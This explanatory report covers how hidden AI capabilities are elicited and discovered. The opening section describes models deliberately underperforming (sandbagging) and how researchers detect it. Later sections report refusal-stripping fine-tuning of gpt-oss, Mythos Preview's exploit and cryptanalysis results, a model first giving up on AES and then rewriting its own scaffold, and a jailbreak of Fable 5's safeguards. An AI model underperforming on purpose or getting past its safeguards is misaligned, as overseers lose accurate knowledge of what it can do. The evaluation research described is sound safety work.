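*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) describes another approach. Attention heads are components that pass information between different parts of the text. The researchers asked four open-weight models the same questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly, and compared which heads were active together. They then switched off a small share of the heads that had become most detached from their usual groups.

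This recovered more of the lost accuracy, on average, than switching off random heads in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. Accuracy under the honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. The same information also improved existing elicitation methods, including ones that change the model's parameters. But the researchers could compare honest and dishonest answers because they had asked for both. A tester looking for an unknown skill may have no honest answers to compare.

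### Does fine-tuning reveal a skill or teach one?

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that the model had the skill because they had locked it themselves. When an ordinary model improves after fine-tuning, it may have had the skill all along or have just learned it. Either way, the skill counts as a capability if somebody could feasibly do the training. A handful of examples may be enough to reveal an existing skill, but teaching a new one usually takes far more data, which may be hard to get if the skill is dangerous.

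*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. In the paper's terms, further training reveals a capability if it makes behaviours already in this set more likely, and creates one if it adds behaviours to the set.

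They borrow the idea of free energy from physics. Training favours answers with low "energy", meaning those that earn high rewards or resemble the demonstrations, but there is a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best compromise has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, and training rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. If β is 0.2, the right answer's probability rises to about 13%. If β is 0.1, it rises to about 96%. Anyone who had sampled a few thousand answers before training could have found this ability, even though it appears new afterward. If the right answer had started at one in a trillion, training with β at 0.1 would have raised it only to about one in 45 million.

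Some tasks need a long series of steps that the original model almost never completes. Li and Liu argue that making these tasks practical requires search, tools, feedback on intermediate steps or new information in addition to rewards. They accept that reinforcement learning can create capabilities when developers combine it with such methods. Supervised fine-tuning can likewise go beyond refining existing behaviour if the demonstrations come from a stronger model or a successful search.

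The obvious practical test is to sample the original model many times and look for the behaviour, but the result depends on the number of samples. Li and Liu offer no single way to measure accessible support, which grows with the sampling budget. A tester who samples a million times may find a skill in the original model and conclude that training revealed it, while one who samples a hundred times may miss the skill and conclude that it is new.

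Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure how much useful information the model takes from the training data. They express the model's surprise at a correct answer in bits. An answer to which it gave a probability of one in four costs 2 bits, and one that it was certain of costs none. Excess description length, or EDL, is

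EDL = total surprise during training − n × average surprise afterwards

where n is the number of training examples. The first term counts the surprise at each answer before the model has trained on it. The second uses the finished model's surprise at new examples, so memorising the training answers doesn't count as useful learning.

Suppose two models both start by guessing on four-option questions and both answer perfectly after 1,000 examples. The first masters the task after one example, so its EDL is 2 bits. It probably had the skill already and only needed to identify the task. The second improves steadily, with an average surprise of 1 bit per example, so its EDL is about 1,000 bits. A model that kept guessing on questions with random answers would have an EDL of zero, because its surprise would be just as high at the end as during training.

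One example can have a large effect, perhaps because it shows the model which of its existing skills to use. Donoway and colleagues note that a model could reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single demonstration can make clear which kind of answer the user wants.

*Bits That Count* (Donoway et al., 2026) tested the measure on several families of models and found that revealing a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In a more direct test of the explanation, the researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication in a different notation, which cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

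EDL depends on the training method, so two teams could get different values from the same model and data. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning. Early results can also be misleading if the model is only learning the required format.

The two accounts can disagree about whether a skill is new. A locked model that almost never solved a mathematics problem would fail a test based on repeated attempts, so the skill would look new after training. But if one demonstration restored the skill, its EDL would be small, which would suggest that the model already had it. EDL would be right in that case, because the researchers knew that the skill was there.

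### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it and begun to modify it. Yet developers had mostly estimated the possible harm from such models by checking how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

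OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system to make a version of the model that almost never refused, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI kept these versions private.

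The biology version improved substantially after learning to use a web browser and training on a mixture of biology questions. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model remained below the expert baseline of 54% at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had made training data specifically for that weakness.

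OpenAI researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, one of the company's closed models. Gpt-oss scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models did about equally well on average.

The hacking version was trained on 264 practice challenges and did slightly better than the original on professional-level ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these hacking tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Web browsing rarely helped either. Most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that the model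 would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that many on a live system would probably attract attention.

The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests some existing open model already scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that hadn't been fine-tuned. The researchers didn't fine-tune the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

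They concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't substantially advance them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group found that even the fine-tuned model fell short of "High" capability in both subjects. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

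This is much better evidence about an attacker's options than a count of refusals, but it still gives only a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. METR (2025) reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores more easily than the conclusion OpenAI drew from them.

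### Open-weight models in 2026

The hacking results from gpt-oss are a poor guide to newer models. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten runs and averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. But in 41 tests of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 tests on average.

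The institutes published this assessment days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, and it doesn't estimate what an attacker could achieve by training the model further. In its separate tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI thought it had probably underestimated the models slightly, because it hadn't tailored its elicitation to them.

Refusals may hide very little of what some of these models can do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. If that is right, further training could make it more dangerous mainly by improving its skills, as with gpt-oss and hacking.

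Developers can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of a model by removing the relevant material before training. An attacker should then have to teach the model the skill, which usually takes more work than restoring one that refusals conceal. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examined this approach in models that work with proteins and found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Developers who rely on filtering therefore still need to test what fine-tuning can restore.

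Thinking Machines, the developer of the open-weight Inkling models, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) for releasing models in stages, each only as open as the evidence supports. A worst-case fine-tuning study is useful evidence because, after the final stage, the developer no longer controls what people train the model to do.

### Why testers need results with and without safeguards

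Helpful-only models let testers tell a refusal from a lack of skill, and METR had asked OpenAI to separate the two kinds of failure in the gpt-oss study. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that a developer can use one helpful-only model to test many capabilities, whereas fine-tuning requires separate training for each dangerous task. But a helpful-only model can still have skills that prompts don't bring out, so testing one doesn't fully replace fine-tuning for each task.

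Tests of a model without its safeguards show what could become available if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model. They don't show what an ordinary user can get, so testers also need to examine the version on sale. Testing each safeguard separately also helps, because one that works can hide the failure of another.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same underlying model with all its biological safeguards, with only the outer classifiers switched off, and with no biological safeguards. With only the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, so the model's own training was providing little protection on this task. A tester who saw only the versions with full safeguards would have missed the problem, because those versions refused every such request. After SecureBio reported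 it, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request even without the classifiers.

Comparisons between models can mislead when testers report only one condition. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones, well ahead of Kimi K3, but UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The American models were more capable, but someone without special access might have got more help with hacking from Kimi K3.

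## Which capabilities were found only after a model was released?

People sometimes discover an ability in a model weeks or years after its developer released it. The model may have had the ability all along without anyone noticing. New tools, more computing power or a better method may have made it usable. Or the developer may have released a better model under a similar name, in which case the ability was new. Reports of these discoveries often don't establish which of these happened. The best check is to try the old model in the new setup and the new model in the old setup.

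### Early cases

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, and it soon became known for failing arithmetic problems that a child could do. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models did much better on such problems when the prompt included worked solutions. That May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" also produced large gains, without any worked solutions. On one set of word problems, the original GPT-3's score rose from about 3% to about 20%. The score of a 2022 version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions rose from about 18% to 79%.

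In these four results, the sentence alone added about 17 percentage points, the newer version alone added about 15, and the two together added 76. A weak form of the ability had therefore been in the original model for nearly two years, and further training made it much stronger. A few players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, noticed the weak form in 2020, when they found that a character did sums better if asked to explain the working.

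When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its documentation described the model as poor at building exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to attack a system. In April 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that a GPT-4 agent had exploited 13 of 15 published flaws. Their scaffold was under 100 lines of code and gave the model a command line, web access and the public description of each flaw. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one. The tools probably don't fully explain the change from OpenAI's 2023 description, because OpenAI had updated GPT-4 since then. GPT-3.5 failed on every flaw with the same scaffold, so the tools weren't enough by themselves.

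Around 2023 and 2024, researchers with access to base models, including GPT-4's, noticed that a model continuing an unsigned text would sometimes correctly name its author. They called this ability "truesight", and few people who used chatbots in 2023 would have expected it. The models needed no tools or modification. Working out who is writing helps a base model continue a text, a task that chat versions rarely perform. The evidence was mostly anecdotal and concerned people who had published a great deal online.

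By 2026, language models could identify anonymous writers in practice. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used them to match pseudonymous accounts to real people or to other accounts. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, their system found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none. It relied largely on facts people had let slip, such as a job, a city or a hobby. This skill is different from recognising a writing style, and it depended on better models as well as search tools.

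### Locating photographs with o3

In September 2023 OpenAI published its safety documentation for the version of GPT-4 that could read images. The company had tested whether the model could work out where a photograph was taken, and concluded that it could usually get no closer than the city. OpenAI considered this limit some protection against people using the model to find someone.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Within about a day, ChatGPT users were posting examples of o3 identifying the city, and sometimes the restaurant or bar, in photographs with no obvious clues. They were using the ordinary product, and OpenAI hadn't changed the model since release. While reasoning, o3 could crop and enlarge parts of a picture and search the web.

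Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street-level pictures, then played five rounds against o3. He lost, scoring about 22,100 points to o3's 23,200 out of a possible 25,000. The model had searched the web in two of the rounds, but its guesses hardly changed when he repeated those rounds without search. It also ignored false location data that he had planted in the image files. Five rounds are too few to rank o3 against the best human players, but they make it unlikely that the viral examples were just luck.

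It is less clear how much of this was new. TechCrunch gave some of the same photographs to o3 and the older GPT-4o, and GPT-4o gave the same correct answer more often than not, and faster. Only o3 recognised a bar in Brooklyn from a purple rhinoceros head on the wall. Much of the ability was therefore probably already in a model that hundreds of millions of people were using. People may have noticed it in o3 as much because they could watch the model enlarge a street sign and reason about it as because of any improvement in accuracy.

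TechCrunch also pointed out that OpenAI's safety report for o3 didn't discuss the problem. Users found it quickly because anyone can easily upload a holiday photograph and check the model's answer against where they took it.

### The attack on HAWK

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected partners. Anthropic already knew the model could find programming mistakes in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other software uses for encryption, but had not yet shown that it could find weaknesses in the underlying mathematics.

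HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or website is genuine. It was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. One Anthropic researcher, working with Mythos Preview, found a much faster way to attack it. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), most of the human advice was about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking results.

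HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Breaking it means recognising that two differently described lattices are the same. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker do this faster, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry that an attacker could find until Mythos Preview found one.

The scaffold ran several copies of the model together in an isolated environment, with access to mathematical software and published research papers. One copy wrongly rejected the crucial idea as infeasible. A second copy got it to work, and the two agreed on the attack after exchanging messages. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

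The expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, and short keys were one of the scheme's attractions. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack. Nobody was using it yet, so the discovery put no real messages at risk.

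Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, so the discovery came within three months of the restricted release. The company mentions no further training of the model for this work. It says language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed in one year, which suggests that the better model mattered a great deal. But it doesn't report giving an older model the same scaffold and $100,000. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from the 60 hours of work by several copies.

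A second result from the same project shows how easily the ability could have gone unnoticed. Another Anthropic researcher asked Mythos Preview to improve the best known attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first the model barely tried because it considered an improvement impossible, and it reported finding nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. Mythos Preview then rewrote its own scaffold to search for new ideas.

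Over the next three days the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, telling the model to aim for something worth publishing and not to switch to an easier cipher. The model then found the main idea for an attack on a version of AES with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, and refined it over a few more days. The attack is between 200 and 800 times faster than the previous best. It is still entirely impractical, because the attacker would need the encrypted forms of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choosing.

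If a cryptographer had asked the model the same question in a chat, it would probably have explained confidently why AES can't be attacked this way. That answer would have been evidence that the model tended not to try, but the cryptographer could easily have mistaken it for evidence that the model lacked the ability. Even after the model succeeded, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Some abilities may be discovered late because the results take so long to check.

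### The RSA factorisations

RSA is a widely used form of encryption. Its security depends on how hard it is to factor a very large number into the two primes that multiply to make it. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. By 2020, the largest anyone had factored was RSA-250, which has 250 digits. In September 2026, two larger ones were factored within 16 days. Both results were soon linked to AI, but only one is known to involve Claude.

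That number is RSA-896, which is 896 bits long. Weis (2026) writes in *RSA-896* that he factored it "with Claude" on 19 September, and he prints the two factors. Anyone can multiply them to confirm the result, though this doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That averages roughly 1,100 GPUs at a time. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis works at Anthropic and used processors that would otherwise have been idle.

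The earlier number was RSA-260, which Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored on 3 September. Lu joked at first that he had used only paper and pencil. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he seemed to have used no AI, but noted that accounts conflicted. Six days later Lu published a technical description. According to kjfriedo's summary of it, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, agents running on Devin, Cognition's product, helped him write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the calculation. The summary doesn't mention Claude.

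Both factorisations used the general number field sieve, the standard algorithm for numbers of this size, rather than a new mathematical method. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped to factor RSA-250, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation and was "certainly feasible". But the calculation had become cheaper. Lu estimated that his version made the most expensive stage about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method, and put the cost of the whole calculation at about $414,000.

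It is hard to call this a hidden ability, because programmers already knew that coding agents could move software from one kind of processor to another. Weis doesn't say which Claude model he used, so we can't tell how long after the model's release he did this, or whether an earlier model could have done it. Even with the same code, someone without a large cluster of GPUs couldn't have finished the calculation in ten days. This method is still far from breaking the RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits that modern websites typically use. But *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Weis's account, reports his view that many organisations with a data centre could now break 1,024-bit keys.

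### A case that testers caught first

Before any general release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model was skilled at writing exploits. In March 2026, the company had written that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The next month, its researchers tested Mythos Preview and found that this was no longer true of the newest model.

The clearest example comes from the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 had already found several flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partial control of the program in 29 more attempts. According to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity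 capabilities* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Mythos Preview's test consisted of 250 attempts, five for each of 50 types of crash, which would make its success rate 72%.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Anthropic made the formal test only after Opus 4.6's earlier attempts. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which normally stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so an exploit that worked in the test would not by itself have taken over a Firefox user's machine. Mythos Preview did escape this kind of protection in another case, by combining four flaws in a web browser.

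In another, fairer test, Anthropic gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash in each run, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at tiers 1 and 2, a little over twice as many as either of the others. It also caused a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and took full control of ten programs that had all the latest security fixes.

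The new model was about twice as good at causing simple crashes, but it could also take complete control, which neither of the others had managed. A pattern like this can arise without any special training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete about 0.6% of its exploits, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete about 74%. A programmer who saw the model improve at single steps might not realize that the whole sequence had become possible.

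Anthropic gives a similar explanation. Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and attribute the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. Outsiders can't check this, and "explicitly" doesn't rule out indirect training, since a model trained to debug software practices much of what an exploit writer does. But if the statement is right, a developer can't predict which dangerous skills a model will have just by listing what it was trained to do.

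The scaffold was simple. Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, started Claude Code and asked it, in a short paragraph, to find a security flaw. Different copies of the model started with different files, and another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. Anthropic had used the same scaffold in earlier searches for flaws, so the new model is the best explanation for most of the improvement. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated company network, which is independent evidence for this explanation.

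Some of the flaws were very old, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic found it in a series of about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other problems. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs separate from one another, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

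Using the model to develop exploits took little security expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening to find a flaw that would let them run code on another machine, and had a working exploit by morning. They weren't typical beginners, since they worked at an AI company and had the model without the usual restrictions. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at exploits was one of the main reasons for limiting its release.

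More recently, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, also while testing models before release. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always been there. The companies reported them to the American government and say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer forms of encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

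Neither company has published its methods or said exactly when it made the discoveries. That is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model already on sale could have found the same weaknesses in the right setup. The companies are also adding safeguards to their commercial models, so they don't seem to assume that only unreleased models could help with such attacks. The weaknesses are separate from the lattice cryptography results that Anthropic shared with experts in November. Those results have attracted much attention, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) judged that the new attack would take vastly more computation against current standards than known attacks do.

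### Could smaller public models have found the same flaws?

Soon after Anthropic's April report, some security companies argued that publicly available models could already do much of what Mythos Preview had done. If they were right, those models had the ability without anyone noticing, and restricting one model would do little to contain it.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested this on flaws that Anthropic had described. He founded AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding software flaws. One test used a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker take complete control of some servers. All eight models he tried found it, including the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which costs about 11 cents per million tokens.

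Fort had helped the models a lot by picking out the one function that contained the flaw, explaining what it did and where its data came from, and asking them to look for security problems. Mythos Preview had started with a whole program. Fort acknowledges that his tests don't show that small models could find and exploit the flaw on their own. He argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search for them, and that the scaffold therefore matters more than the model.

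The results were much more mixed on the old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on a subtle arithmetic error. The larger gpt-oss model explained the whole problem in a single answer, while Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, wrongly labeled the code robust.

The most damaging result came from a reader, Chase Brower, who found that the smaller gpt-oss model still reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort then tested six models three times each on the old and repaired code. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but three also reported a flaw in the repaired code every time. Only the larger gpt-oss model was right in all six of its runs. A model that reports flaws in all code will always report one where a real flaw exists, so much of the perfect score on FreeBSD is weak evidence of skill. Fort added these results to his article within two days.

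The small models also didn't produce a working attack. Fort asked them how to fit a long sequence of instructions into a space that was too small for it, a problem that Mythos Preview had solved by splitting the attack into parts. None of them suggested that solution. Several proposed others that looked plausible to Fort, but he didn't test them.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test that gave models less help. Semgrep, which also sells security software, gave five public models the whole file containing each flaw and eight attempts to find it. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function in all eight answers but made it the main finding only once. GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and how it worked in two of eight attempts. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven, but each time it named a different problem first.

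The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of its mechanism every time. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 gave a full explanation in one of eight attempts and a partial one in the other seven. Semgrep concludes that the models couldn't find the flaws without extremely revealing hints. That seems a little too harsh given its FreeBSD results, unless showing a model the relevant function counts as such a hint.

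Semgrep's test may also have underestimated the public models. Semgrep describes a simple prompt, while Anthropic's agents could run the program, test their guesses and try again. Eight attempts are also few compared with Anthropic's thousand. But Anthropic spread those runs over many files, and it doesn't say how often Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw when it started with the file that contains it. Neither Fort nor Semgrep tested Mythos Preview, so nobody has published the most useful comparison. It would give Mythos Preview and the public models the same files, tools and number of attempts, and count each model's false alarms.

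AISLE's *System Over Model* answers part of the objection. The company built a simple scanner that searches a whole codebase without being told where to look, and reports that it repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw with models as small as the smaller gpt-oss. The scanner also found new flaws in FreeBSD that the project's maintainers confirmed. This is better evidence than the first experiment, because a leading prompt can't explain the maintainers' confirmation. But it is evidence about finding flaws, and the large difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was in exploiting them.

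Some headlines went further than the evidence. The Decoder's was *the myth of claude mythos crumbles*, but the article itself accepts that the tests don't cast doubt on the model's overall performance. Most likely, public models could already recognise many of these flaws once something had narrowed the search, and a good scaffold could do some of that narrowing. The public models were much less reliable at telling real flaws from false ones, and nobody has shown them building the most difficult exploits. Open-weight models may catch up. AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable on cyber tasks to Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier, but warned that this didn't predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview.

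### Why these cases give no rate

These cases can't show how often released models have undiscovered abilities. Each is listed because somebody found something surprising and published it. Nobody keeps a list of the models that people explored for years without a surprise, and discoveries that criminals or intelligence services kept secret wouldn't appear here. The choice of cases also depends on what counts as a new ability. The 2025 espionage campaign is left out because it mostly combined skills that programmers already knew about, and the ability reported in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 needs closer study before anyone can say how new it was.

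The delays aren't comparable either, because testing o3 required only one photograph, while the attack on HAWK required $100,000 and a researcher who thought it worth trying. A long delay may mean that an ability was well hidden, or only that nobody with enough money had looked for it.

| Ability | Time from release to discovery | Had the model changed? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
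| Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 | Nearly two years | Yes, for the strongest results | Partly unnoticed, partly a better model |
| Exploiting published flaws with GPT-4 | 13 months | Yes, OpenAI had updated it | Mostly new tools |
| Naming authors with base models | About a year | No | Unnoticed |
| Locating photographs with o3 | About a day | No | A better model, building on an ability that was partly known |
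| Attacking HAWK with Mythos Preview | Under three months from restricted release | No change reported | A new model with a large budget |
| Factoring RSA-896 with Claude | Unknown, as Weis names no model | Unknown | Computing power and known programming skills |

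## How dangerous was the capability reported in Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked, and the American government's response took the model offline for nearly three weeks. The public evidence suggests that weaker models could have provided all or nearly all of what the researchers got. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and it doesn't show what else the same method could have made the model do.

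### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. A serious flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could therefore have given the public some of Mythos 5's hacking ability.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic about its finding first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including those from other companies.

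Early the next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received an order putting the models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

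On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to tell the government about malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the controls back, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

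### The administration's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his lead official on AI, set out the administration's case on X on 13 June. In his account, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when he refused. He pointed out that Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and he considered a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon to be serious.

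According to this argument, the danger of the bypass depends on the abilities behind the safeguard. Those abilities were considerable, since Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, had already written working exploits far more reliably than earlier models. But the argument holds only if the bypass gave access to them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that it did, and that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic denies this, and the administration has published no evidence for it.

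Officials also complained about how Anthropic had responded. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said Anthropic's initial position was that "this is not a real issue". In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source blames a "lack of seriousness" and says the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. People close to Anthropic replied that it never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in their first call. Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that a week after the order, Trump said the company had "behaved very responsibly", though he seems to have meant its conduct after the order.

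If the complaint is accurate, the order partly reflected officials' loss of trust in the company, and a company can respond badly to a trivial finding as well as a grave one. Officials may also have had other motives. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the bypass. Herrera and Nolan also relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The severity of the order is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the Amazon finding was.

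### Anthropic's case

On the evening of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the finding as a small number of minor, previously known software flaws. It added that other public models could find them without a bypass.

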